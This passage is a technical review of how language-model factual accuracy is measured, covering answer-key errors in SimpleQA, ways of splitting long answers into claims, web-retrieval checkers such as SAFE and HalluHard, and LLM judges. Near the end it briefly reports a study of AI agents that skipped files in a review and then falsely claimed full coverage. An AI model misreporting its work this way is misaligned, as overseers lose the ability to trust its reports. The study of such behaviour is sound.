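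When a question has several valid answers, the evaluator can accept them all or rewrite the question so that only one remains. Min and colleagues collected data for both approaches. Their annotators paired each answer with a minimal rewrite of the question and recorded different names for the same answer, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Jeffrey Jordan. One of their questions is in which season Meredith and Derek marry in *Grey's Anatomy*. They marry informally in season 5 and legally in season 7. The SimpleQA grading prompt also has a question about their marriage, but it includes the word "legally", which leaves one answer.

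It is hard to list every acceptable answer to a question. When Min and colleagues compared the answers that different annotators had found for the same questions, agreement was only 60.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, and reviewers had to change the answers to 24% of the questions. After that review, agreement with the researchers' own judgement was 89.0 on a sample of 50. If a correct answer is missing from the list, a reply that gives it will be marked wrong, so the evaluator should look up unfamiliar answers before rejecting them.

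Some questions can't have a complete answer key. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026), a study of how to detect ambiguous questions, leaves open-ended questions out of its scoring because no finite list could cover the good answers. It also leaves out questions like "Who won?", where the only sensible response is to ask for more context. Both kinds are unsuitable for a short-answer test, even though users ask them.

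Reputable sources may also disagree about the answer to a clear question. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. An evaluator should first look for a better source, such as an official record, since one of the two may be wrong. If no source settles the matter, evaluators usually remove the question, as Haas and colleagues did.

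Another option is to keep a disputed question in the test, label it "disputed", and exclude it from the error rate. The evaluator can then report separately whether the model mentions the disagreement, since a reply that does so is the most useful to a reader. Removing every disputed question makes the test cleaner, but the remaining questions are easier than the ones people really ask.

### Key errors and good models

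Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong. The answer key is wrong on 30 other questions, which the model answers correctly. The evaluator marks all 50 answers as errors and reports an error rate of 5%, when the true rate is 2%. Mistakes in the key account for 30 of the 50 marked errors, or 60%.

More generally, let e be the model's true error rate and k the share of wrong entries in the key. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, and a wrong answer never happens to match a wrong entry, then

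marked error rate = e + k(1 − e)

The second term is the part due to the key. For a key with 3% wrong entries:

| True error rate | Marked error rate | Share of marked errors due to the key |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 41.8% | 4% |
| 20% | 22.4% | 11% |
| 10% | 12.7% | 21% |
| 5% | 7.9% | 36% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 60% |
| 0.5% | 3.5% | 86% |

A faulty key barely affects a weak model's result, but it can account for most of a strong model's marked errors. It also understates improvement. If a model's true error rate falls from 5% to 2%, a 60% reduction, its marked error rate falls by only 37%. A model that knew every answer would score 97% with this key. A higher score would suggest that the model had learned the answers from the test itself, or that its training data contained the same mistakes as the key. Epoch AI suspects that one of the models it tested, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, had seen SimpleQA Verified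 questions in training.

To check SimpleQA, a third annotator answered 1,000 of its questions, and the automatic grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. Wei and colleagues read those 56 and found that 15 were grader mistakes and 28 came from faults in the questions or the answer key. Only 13 were the annotator's own errors, in which the answer was incomplete or contradicted the page the annotator had cited. The annotator's own error rate was therefore 1.3%, compared with the 5.6% that the grader marked wrong.

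The issue came up in public in 2026, after the startup Oumi used SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to test AI Overviews, Google's generated search summaries, for the *New York Times*. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that 85% of the answers were correct in October and 91% in February, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Google objected that SimpleQA contains incorrect information and doesn't reflect what people search for.

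Google's criticism of the answer key is fair, but it doesn't explain most of the errors. If 3% of the questions are faulty and each one produced a marked error, they would account for a fifth of the errors in October and a third in February. The real shares are probably lower, because an answer to an ambiguous question may still match the key. Oumi also graded the answers with its own AI model, which makes mistakes too. People could settle the disagreement by rereading the roughly 390 answers marked wrong in February.

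Rereading the answers marked wrong is generally the easiest way to deal with mistakes in the answer key. An evaluator who has 50 of 1,000 answers marked wrong can check all 50 by hand in a day or two. The evaluator should then correct the key and rescore every model, since correcting it only where one model failed would give that model an unfair advantage. The evaluator should also check a sample of answers marked correct, in case some match a wrong entry in the key.

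### What short answers predict about long ones

People often use chatbots for explanations rather than single facts, so a short-answer score is more useful if it also predicts errors in longer text. When Wei and colleagues released SimpleQA, they left open whether it does. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* by asking models for the same facts in both short and long answers.

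The researchers chose 600 Wikipedia articles in 15 categories, half from the most viewed and half from the least viewed. For each article, a language model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts together. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found errors in 77. They then put the questions to 16 open models that are small by current standards, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers against the key. Its grades matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

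Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either form, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. For nearly every model, 73% to 78% of the facts were right in both forms or wrong in both. Much of this agreement came from facts that a model didn't know in either form, and every model was wrong in both forms more often than it was right in both.

A made-up example in the same range makes the size of the mismatch clearer. Suppose a model gets 45% of the facts right in short answers and 40% in long ones, and 75% of the facts have the same grade. Then the 100 facts in a typical sample divide as follows:

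| | Right in the long answer | Wrong in the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the short answer | 30 | 15 |
| Wrong in the short answer | 10 | 45 |

Overall accuracy differs by only 5 points between the short and long answers, but of the 45 facts the model gets right in short form, it gets 15 wrong in the long answer. The short score is therefore a fair guide to the model's average accuracy here, but it poorly predicts whether a particular fact in a long answer is right.

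Accuracy in the long answers also varied with the order of the facts, falling steadily from 51.3% for the first fact in the question to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of handling several requests at once. That may be part of it, but the later questions were probably harder too. If order alone had caused the drop, accuracy on the short questions should have averaged at least 51%, and for most models it was lower.

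They also found that errors came in runs. A model's chance of getting the next fact right rose from 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row, and fell from 45% to 24% after three wrong ones. They see this as a sign that mistakes lead to further mistakes. But models know some subjects better than others, so right and wrong answers would cluster by subject even if no answer influenced the next.

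The long questions in this study specified which facts to include. In ordinary use, a model can leave out facts it would get wrong, which would make long answers more accurate than expected from short-answer scores, or add details that nobody asked for, which would make them less accurate. An evaluator who wants an error rate for long answers therefore has to measure it on long answers, where there is usually no key that covers everything the model might write.

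## Splitting long answers into checkable claims

Evaluators often score a long answer by its factual precision, the share of its claims that have support. A language model usually splits the answer into claims, a step called decomposition. Two careful ways of splitting the same text can give very different scores.

### The steps

An evaluator first selects the sentences that assert something checkable. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) defines a verifiable claim as one that describes a single event or state, with any details of time, place or relation needed to identify it. Advice, opinions and fiction don't qualify. In the paper's tests, GPT-4's biographies averaged about two verifiable claims per sentence, while its stories averaged 0.03.

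The evaluator then splits the selected sentences. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) uses the example of a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1921. Splitting it at "and" gives two claims, but the second begins with "He", so nobody could check it without the first.

Restoring the missing context is called decontextualisation. Here it only means replacing "He" with "Albert Einstein", but other claims need a date, a place or the user's question. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, restore the context before splitting. They also instruct the model to identify relations such as cause, comparison and negation, which splitting can destroy. For example, "sales fell because the factory closed" could become "sales fell" and "the factory closed",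 which might both be true even if the closure did not cause the fall.

Finally, the evaluator discards duplicates. Tran and colleagues convert each claim into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treat two claims as duplicates if their similarity is at least 0.92 on a scale where 1 means identical. The two Einstein claims have a similarity of 0.41, so both stay. A fixed threshold can discard claims that aren't duplicates, because two claims that differ only in a date can have a similarity close to 1 even though one is true and the other false.

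### FActScore

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the approach that most later methods build on. They collected biographies written by three commercial systems: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, which retrieves sources before it answers. They split each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each carry one piece of information. Human annotators then labelled each fact according to whether Wikipedia supported it. The score of a biography is

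supported facts / all facts

and a system's score is the average over its biographies. ChatGPT scored 58%.

Biographies suit this method because they consist mostly of names, dates and jobs, and Wikipedia covers many of the people. But a true fact that Wikipedia leaves out counts as unsupported, so some of the 42% of ChatGPT's facts that were marked unsupported may be true.

Human labels are expensive, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic estimator. It retrieves passages for each fact and has a language model decide whether they support it. They reported that the estimated score for a system differed from the human score by less than 2%. The share of wrong verdicts can be much higher, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose annotators find support for 580 of 1,000 facts. An estimator that rejects 80 of the supported facts and accepts 80 of the unsupported ones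 also gives a score of 58%, even though 160 of its verdicts are wrong.

Min and colleagues used the estimator to score 6,500 texts from 13 more models. Human annotation would have cost $26,000, or $4 per text. GPT-4 and ChatGPT scored higher than the publicly available models.

### Repairing the claims

FActScore's splitting instructions work less well outside biographies. Song and colleagues point out that a splitter following them extracts everything, including statements nobody could check. One answer in their study compared the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero cape. If a splitter turns that comparison into a claim, the judge will probably find no support for it, and the model loses points for a figure of speech. FActScore also leaves pronouns in place, as in a claim about "his notable film credits" that doesn't name the actor.

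VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims. It gives the language model one sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after, so that the model can fill in names and dates as it splits the sentence. For answers to questions, it also includes the question.

To test the extraction, Song and colleagues had three annotators compare VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, an earlier method that inherited FActScore's instructions. The annotators read 120 texts from eight sources and preferred SAFE's claims in only 26 of 360 judgments. But the comparison favoured VeriScore in two ways. Annotators had to choose the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore is designed to produce. To save time and money, the researchers also ran SAFE without its final step, which discards claims that aren't worth checking.

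Restoring context to a claim can introduce errors. Suppose a biography of Marie Curie says "She moved to Paris in 1891", and the splitter rewrites this as "Marie Curie, who won two Nobel Prizes in chemistry, moved to Paris in 1891". A judge might reject the whole claim because the added description is wrong, even though the original statement is correct. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2025) gives the judge both the short claim and the version with context. The judge uses the context to work out who "she" is, but gives a verdict only on the short claim.

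Some sentences have more than one reading. In "Smith replaced Jones as chairman after his heart attack", either man could have had the heart attack. Claimify, a method that Metropolitansky and Larson published in 2025, tries to resolve such ambiguity from the surrounding text and extracts no claim if the meaning stays unclear. Metropolitansky and Larson assess a set of claims by whether the text implies each claim, whether each claim makes sense on its own, and whether the set covers everything checkable. Leaving out unclear sentences prevents the judge from checking a misreading, but vague writing then gets less scrutiny, so an evaluator should report how many sentences the splitter skipped.

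Repeated and trivial claims can inflate a score. The annotators in Song and colleagues' study complained that SAFE had turned one statement about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". If 6 of the 10 substantial claims in an answer have support, its score is 60%. Adding ten trivial claims that all have support would raise it to 80%. *Core* (Jiang and colleagues, 2024) filters the claims after splitting and keeps an informative set that doesn't overlap. Evaluators can apply it to the output of any splitter.

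### The size of a claim

Even splitters that avoid all these faults can differ in how much information they put in each claim. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry" contains only one mistake, the field of her first prize, which was physics.

| Way of splitting | Claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence | Marie Curie, born in Warsaw in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes, both in chemistry (false) | 0 of 1, or 0% |
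| Birth facts together | Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 (true)<br>Curie won two Nobel Prizes (true)<br>Both of Curie's Nobel Prizes were in chemistry (false) | 2 of 3, or 67% |
| Birth facts apart | Curie was born in Warsaw (true)<br>Curie was born in 1867 (true)<br>Curie won two Nobel Prizes (true)<br>Both of Curie's Nobel Prizes were in chemistry (false) | 3 of 4, or 75% |
| Each prize's field apart | Curie was born in Warsaw (true)<br>Curie was born in 1867 (true)<br>Curie won two Nobel Prizes (true)<br>Curie's first Nobel Prize was in chemistry (false)<br>Curie's second Nobel Prize was in chemistry (true) | 4 of 5, or 80% |

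Every claim in the table follows from the sentence, and each list covers the whole sentence. The scores differ because each list divides the true and false parts into different numbers of claims. Splitting a sentence into smaller claims doesn't always raise the score. If the sentence had said that both prizes were in literature, judging each prize's field separately would have produced two false claims out of five, lowering the score from 75% to 60%.

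Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had five models write biographies of 500 people, then checked both the sentences and the individual claims against Wikipedia. Depending on the model, 35% to 53% of sentences were correct, compared with 65% to 79% of claims. Part of the gap arises because they removed subjective claims but kept every sentence. The models ranked in the same order on both measures, except that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were within about one percentage point of each other on each, swapped places.

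In the same study, small claims were graded more consistently than sentences. When a second language model regraded samples of 400 units, it agreed with the first on 89% to 92% of claims but only 82% to 85% of sentences. Bouchard and colleagues think this is because a small claim is more precise, while a sentence may contain both correct and incorrect parts.

They also checked how well Gemini 2.5 Flash had split the answers. Two of the researchers read 410 claims from 15 answers and found that 409 were faithful to the text. Thirteen claims made sense only with the surrounding text, and the model had missed three claims. The sample of answers is small, but the result suggests that a current model can split this kind of text with few distortions.

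A faithfulness check like this rules out claims that the text doesn't make, but it cannot determine how large the claims should be. For example, it leaves open whether "born in Warsaw in 1867" is one piece of information or two. All four lists in the Curie example would pass the check, even though their scores range from 0% to 80%.

### Partial credit and whole sentences

Keeping related details together helps a judge find the right evidence, but then one wrong detail makes the entire claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to keep the context and still give partial credit. It writes each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and attaches details such as time or place as qualifiers. It searches for evidence on the complete fact, and the judge then marks which parts are wrong.

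The Curie sentence could be split into the fact that Curie was born in Warsaw, with the qualifier 1867, and the fact that she won two Nobel Prizes, with the qualifier chemistry. The method counts each fact and each qualifier as a unit, so three of the four units are correct and the score is 75%. If a fact counted as correct only when its qualifier was also correct, the score would be 50%.

A qualifier can appear on several facts, so TriQua also removes repeats. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence describes Ronaldo winning two trophies at Corinthians. The splitter attaches "played for Corinthians" to both trophies, which makes four units out of three pieces of information. Counting the repeated unit once prevents a mistake about the club from lowering the score twice.

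Liu and colleagues tested TriQua on 157 ChatGPT biographies with human labels from the FActScore study. They repeated the test with five language models doing the splitting and judging:

| Method | Correlation with human scores | Average error per biography |
|---|---|---|
| TriQua | 0.89 to 0.91 | 7.9 to 8.5 points |
| TriQua, each fact and its qualifiers counted as one claim | 0.88 to 0.90 | 9.2 to 10.1 points |
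| VeriScore | 0.88 to 0.89 | 8.7 to 9.0 points |

The advantage over VeriScore is small. It is also weak evidence about which size of claim is best, because the human scores count atomic facts, and a method that counts similarly small units should come closer to them. With an average error of about 8 points, a method can estimate a system's overall score well and still be unreliable on a single answer.

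By contrast, *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole where possible. It selects the checkable sentences and links the pairs of people, places and things that each sentence connects. If the links form a single compact network, a judge checks the sentence as a whole. If the network is spread out or in separate pieces, the judge checks each link with the full sentence in view. When the evidence doesn't settle some of the links, the method turns those into new claims and searches again.

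To test this, Wang and colleagues took 6,953 claims that people had extracted and labelled, and used GPT-5.1 to match them to the sentences they came from. That gave them 5,020 labelled sentences from 380 answers. Two annotators checked 500 of the matches and agreed with GPT-5.1 on 97.4% and 95.2% of them.

They then compared ElementCheck with VeriScore on 2,468 sentences that both methods covered. In deciding whether a sentence was supported, ElementCheck had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on supported and unsupported sentences) of 73.8% and VeriScore had 74.4%, too close to show which was better. ElementCheck did better when the judge also had to distinguish contradicted sentences from undecidable ones, scoring 57.1% to VeriScore's 51.8%. The test required a verdict on each sentence. ElementCheck produces these directly, while VeriScore's claim verdicts had to be combined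 first.

ElementCheck also takes less work in some respects, since it checked about 18 sentences per answer, whereas VeriScore checked 34 claims and SAFE 94. But it counts a sentence as false if even one link is contradicted, so the Curie sentence gets no credit for its correct parts. ElementCheck's share of supported sentences is therefore not comparable with FActScore's share of supported claims.

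### When splitting causes errors

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) found that FActScore results depend on the method used to split the text. Some of this variation comes from the splitter's mistakes. If the splitter turns a correct sentence into a false claim, the score of the model that wrote the sentence drops. Checking the claims against the original text catches these mistakes and takes much less work than fact-checking the claims.

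In *Decomposition Dilemmas* (2025), Hu, Long and Wang sort the typical mistakes in splitting claims into missing context, ambiguity, splitting too far, and changes of meaning. They found that splitting can make verification worse when the original claim is short and the judge is strong. A strong judge can handle a short claim whole, so splitting it adds opportunities for error with little benefit.

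Liu and colleagues saw the same thing on a collection of short claims that came with evidence. They measured F1, which combines the share of relevant claims a judge finds with the share of its picks that are correct. Their largest judge scored 86.2% on the unsplit claims, 85.9% after splitting with TriQua and 83.6% after splitting with VeriScore. With a smaller judge, the gap between no splitting and TriQua widened to about four points. The main cause was that a claim counted as supported only if all its parts did, so wrongly rejecting one part meant rejecting a true claim.

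That rule becomes harsher as the number of claims grows. If a judge wrongly rejected 3% of true claims, independently of each other, it would reject about 22% of entirely correct texts with 8 claims each, and about 50% of those with 23. If the evaluator reports the share of supported claims instead, these errors don't accumulate in the same way, and the judge would still accept 97% of true claims on average.

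Magomere and colleagues ran two sets of splitting instructions on the same small language model and had the same judge check the resulting claims. FActScore's instructions averaged 22.9 claims per text and an F1 of 65.5%, while VeriScore's averaged 8.3 claims and an F1 of 69.8%. The researchers then trained a splitter, rewarding it both for well-formed claims and for correct verdicts from the judge. It produced 8.1 claims per text and reached an F1 of 71.8%. The best claim size probably depends on the judge, so a splitter trained for one judge may not suit another.

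Splitting still has advantages that tests with supplied evidence don't show. Song and colleagues found that web searches often fail on long, complex claims, and a search for one date or place is more likely to find a relevant page. Wang and colleagues found that extra checking of the parts helped with complex sentences but did little for simple ones. But some statements lose their meaning when split. For example, no list of smaller facts is equivalent to the claim, taken from Song and colleagues, that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

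The right size of claim depends on how people will use the measurement. The share of sentences that are correct suits a reader who needs every detail in a sentence to be right, while a developer looking for particular mistakes needs smaller claims. To compare models, an evaluator should use the same splitter for all of them and publish its instructions and the average number of claims per answer. Splitting a sample of the answers again into claims of a different size would show whether the ranking depends on claim size.

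## Checking claims against retrieved evidence

An evaluator splits a long answer into claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a judge compare the claim with the evidence. An error by either the search or the judge can produce a wrong verdict.

### One claim from query to verdict

*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. The first step in checking it is to choose a search query. Some methods use the claim itself, while others have a language model write the query.

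The search engine returns titles, links and snippets, which averaged 24 words in this study. For the smartphone claim, the snippets gave growth figures for single quarters and years but not for the whole period. VeriScore, which reads only snippets, returned a verdict of not enough evidence.

Wan and colleagues' method, FaStfact, opens the pages behind the links. These pages averaged about 7,000 words, so it splits them into passages and keeps the ones whose words best match the claim. One passage contained a table of annual phone sales, with 297 million in 2010 and 1,424 million in 2015. The judge then rejected the claim, which was correct.

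The judge's reasoning was poor, though. It calculated the growth for each year, which fell from 59% to 14%, and rejected the claim because growth was not a steady 27%. But a claim about annual growth over several years usually refers to the average rate, which was about 37%. The claim is still false, but the same reasoning would have rejected a true claim of 37%.

FaStfact's judge can label a claim as supported, refuted, facing conflicting evidence, or lacking enough evidence. A claim is supported only if the evidence backs every part of it. The judge can also mark a claim as unverifiable, for example if it is an opinion that the splitter should have left out.

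If the evidence doesn't settle the claim, the evaluator can search again. In the judge that Fan and colleagues built for HalluHard, a language model decides after each search whether it has enough evidence, and rewrites the query if it doesn't. It can search up to five times, retrieving five results each time, and typically opens up to two web pages and one PDF per search. The judge receives about 1,500 words of the most relevant text. If it still can't decide, another model with its own web search takes over.

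### Wikipedia or the open web

An evaluator can search a fixed collection of documents, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, or the open web. With a fixed collection, anyone can repeat the test on the same evidence, but coverage is limited, as with FActScore.

The web covers far more, but search results change over time and depend heavily on the query. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, searched for evidence on the same answers using either individual claims or whole sentences as queries. Only 17% of the pages found with claims were also found with sentences. For about 60% of claims, the two searches had at least one page in common. An evaluator who uses the web should therefore save the queries, the search dates and the text of every page, so that others can check the verdicts.

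The web also contains more wrong pages, and many of them copy from each other, so five pages with the same date may all come from one source. If a language model invents an opening date for a bridge and someone publishes its answer as an article, a later search may retrieve that article as support for the invented date. A copy of Wikipedia saved before the model's release can't contain that model's output, though it can contain other mistakes.

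A compromise is to search trusted sources first. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations through Domain-Grounded Tiered Retrieval* (Haque, Mehdi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this to correct a model's answers before users see them. It searches specialised archives for the subject, such as medical or legal databases, discards irrelevant documents, and turns to the open web only if the archives don't provide enough support. If the web doesn't either, the system returns an apology instead of an answer. An evaluator could search in the same order and leave a claim undecided if neither search finds enough evidence.

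### SAFE

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SAFE, which made web search a common way to check long answers. SAFE first rewrites claims to make sense on their own and drops irrelevant ones. For each remaining claim, a language model writes a Google query, reads the snippets, and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, the model decides whether the results support the claim.

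SAFE's developers compared its verdicts with crowd workers' labels on about 16,000 facts from the FActScore biographies. The two agreed on 72%. The developers re-examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76. SAFE cost about $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the crowd workers.

These results show that SAFE was a cheap alternative to crowd workers on biographies, but they don't establish its accuracy. The developers re-examined only disagreements, so they couldn't detect facts that SAFE and the crowd workers both got wrong. If the 100 re-examined cases were typical, SAFE was wrong on 24% of the 28% of facts where the two disagreed, or about 7% of all facts, plus any that both got wrong.

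The comparison also gave SAFE an advantage. The crowd workers had judged each fact against Wikipedia, while SAFE could search the whole web. A worker who followed the instructions could be marked wrong on a true fact that was missing from Wikipedia. Biographies are also easier to check through snippets than technical subjects are. On research questions, Fan and colleagues found that half of the errors SAFE made and their judge avoided happened because SAFE had too little of the source text.

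### Faster methods

SAFE runs a language model many times for each claim. The following estimates are for an answer with 14 sentences and 23 claims, which is typical of the answers that Rajendhran and colleagues describe:

| Method | Runs of a language model | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 198 | 115 |
| VeriScore | 37 | 23 |
| FaStfact, if two-thirds of claims need no search | 9 | 8 |
| VeriFastScore | 1 | 14 |

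VeriFastScore runs a web search for each sentence of the answer and puts all the snippets into one prompt with the answer. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, lists the claims and gives a verdict on each in a single pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on claims and verdicts from VeriScore. VeriFastScore was 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore, which takes about 100 seconds per answer. Training mattered, because GPT-4o did badly at the same task with only a prompt and a few examples.

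VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 across answers and 0.94 across the models that wrote them. Individual verdicts matched less well. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different verdict on about 18%, and it missed 15%. It is therefore better suited to ranking models than to finding the errors in a particular answer. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, so they don't show how often either method is right.

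FaStfact reduces the number of searches by using the judge model's stored knowledge. The model labels each claim as it extracts it, with options that include "likely supported" and "unsure". FaStfact accepts a label without a search only if the label is definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability. This settled about 66% of the claims in GPT-4o's answers.

Wan and colleagues compared the methods on 400 long answers. They used a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the answer has the right number of them:

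| Method | Average score | Difference from human score | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | 0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | 0.107 | 22,848 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | 0.168 | 49,622 |

FaStfact used about a ninth as many tokens as SAFE. Tokens are the pieces of text a language model processes, and their number largely determines the cost.

FaStfact is less accurate than the average suggests, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out. It scored biographies 0.156 too high and answers from HelloBench, a set of open-ended questions, 0.114 too low. The annotators produced the human scores by correcting FaStfact's own claims and verdicts, which probably biased their labels towards its output. Skipping searches is also risky when a fact has changed since the judge was trained, or when the judge has learned the same falsehood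 as the model it is checking.

Wan and colleagues attribute many inconclusive verdicts to snippets, as in the smartphone example. But missing evidence should lower a score, so it doesn't explain why VeriScore and SAFE both scored the answers too high. Repeated and trivial claims may have contributed.

### HalluHard

HalluHard, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, requires models to cite their sources. The judge can then check whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. For example, a model might correctly cite the SimpleQA paper but say the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper exists, but it says the answers shouldn't change over time, so the claim fails.

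The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research and medicine and 200 on programming. The legal questions come mostly from an earlier study of legal AI tools, and the medical ones from published guidelines. The research questions come from abstracts of papers published by 2023, half of them with 5 to 30 citations and half with more than 1,000. After each of the model's first two answers, another language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns.

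To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used only 100 of the questions in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. In programming, they used all 200 questions and counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a made-up package, installation command or function. The published rates therefore come from 500 conversations per model. They include these results:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking with search |
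|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Web search halved Claude Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate, but its rate in programming rose slightly, as did GPT-5.2's rate in law. The averages combine percentages of claims with percentages of whole answers, so the rates for each field are more informative.

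On research questions, search reduced the share of claims whose source didn't exist or didn't match the citation from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Subtracting these from the overall rates gives the share of claims that cited a real source that didn't fully support them. That share fell from about 45% to 23% for Claude, but only from 47% to 46% for GPT-5.2.

Fan and colleagues point out that models often can't open PDFs from the links they find, so they may cite a paper without having read it. GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, while Claude cited more encyclopaedic sources. Part of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read.

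Error rates rose in later turns in law, research and medicine, but fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower. In research conversations, 4% to 20% of the incorrect references from the first turn appeared again later, depending on the model.

These rates are high partly because the rules are strict. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, or if any detail of the citation is wrong. The judge rejected a citation to a real article because the model gave its pages as 637–644 instead of 637–645. A HalluHard rate is therefore not the share of false statements, and it isn't comparable with a FActScore result. The models date from 2025, so the figures don't describe the newest ones.

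### Errors in retrieval and matching

Sometimes the evidence for a claim exists but is missing from the text the judge receives. One claim in the HalluHard tests was that leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, can contribute to a rare particle decay. A review article supported this, but SAFE rejected the claim because it found only snippets from the article that described it in general terms.

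A search can also find the wrong person. If a biography of the elder Clay Matthews credits him with the career sack total of his son, who has the same name, a page about the son will appear to confirm the claim. Adding a birth year or team to the query reduces the risk. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) avoided relying on search results by testing 29 models on his own biography, which he could check himself. Citations that give only an author and a year cause similar confusion because several works may fit.

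A retrieved passage can be related to a claim without supporting it. In one legal answer, a model cited a trademark case about the name "Fish-Fri" for a general rule on puns and double meanings. The automated judge accepted the citation because the court had discussed the name's phonetic spelling. A human annotator read the opinion and found no such rule.

Old pages can support claims that are no longer true. A page from 2021 will confirm that Elizabeth II is the British monarch, though she died in 2022. The evaluator should give the judge the dates of the answer and each page. For facts that change, the judge should prefer the most recent reliable page.

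Finally, a judge may treat a failed search as proof that something doesn't exist. In another legal answer, the judge found a real court decision online but couldn't verify its volume and page numbers, so it rejected the citation. A human annotator confirmed the numbers were correct. In programming, a web search for a function can fail because the function is defined elsewhere in the user's code. This is another reason Fan and colleagues judge each programming answer as a whole.

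### Undecided claims

Even a careful search leaves some claims undecided, and the evaluator has to choose how to count them. Let S be the number of supported claims, R the number refuted, and U the number undecided. Wan and colleagues' annotators labelled the claims in answers to questions from LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. Per 1,000 relevant claims, S was about 855, R was 45 and U was 100. The same verdicts give different error rates:

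| Treatment of undecided claims | Formula | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count as errors | (R + U) / (S + R + U) | 14.5% |
| Count as correct | R / (S + R + U) | 4.5% |
| Exclude | R / (S + R) | 5.0% |

If the verdicts on the other claims are right, the true error rate is between 4.5% and 14.5%, depending on how many of the undecided claims are false. Excluding the undecided claims gives the true rate only if they are false as often as the rest. They are probably false more often, because true statements tend to leave more evidence. Excluding them also rewards a model for making obscure claims that nobody can check.

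VeriScore and FaStfact count undecided claims as unsupported. This is reasonable for measuring how many claims are unsupported, but it doesn't measure how many are false. HalluHard counts an undecided claim as a hallucination if the judge can't find the source or can't tell which source the citation refers to, but not if a technical fault blocks the source page.

An evaluator can narrow the range by having a person research a random sample of the undecided claims. Suppose the person resolves 50 of the 100 undecided claims and finds that 20 are false. About 40 of the 100 are then likely to be false, which puts the error rate at (45 + 40) / 1,000, or 8.5%. The sample is small, so the evaluator should also report how many claims the search left undecided.

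## Using a language model as the judge

Most of the methods described so far rely on a language model's verdicts, which depend on the prompt and the choice of model.

### What the judge receives

A judge's prompt usually contains a question, the answer or claim to check, a reference answer or evidence, instructions, and the labels to choose from. Changing any of these can change the verdict.

A judge that receives a whole answer has to give one verdict on all its claims, so a single wrong date can decide the verdict. A one-word reference answer, such as "Melbourne", can't show whether the other details in an answer are true. An evaluator who supplies both a reference answer and the source behind it has to specify which one takes priority. The prompt for *MemArena* (2026), a test of personal memory assistants, instructs the judge to treat the original conversation as the truth and the reference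 answer as only a hint.

A judge with only two labels must assign one even to claims it can't decide. Extra labels avoid this but create more borderline cases. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether AI agents that had skipped some files in a review admitted the gap, failed to mention it, or claimed to have covered everything. It judged each of 774 cases eight times, and its verdicts varied in 69 of them. In 43 of those, the verdicts were split between failing to mention the gap and falsely claiming full coverage.

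### The Helsinki study

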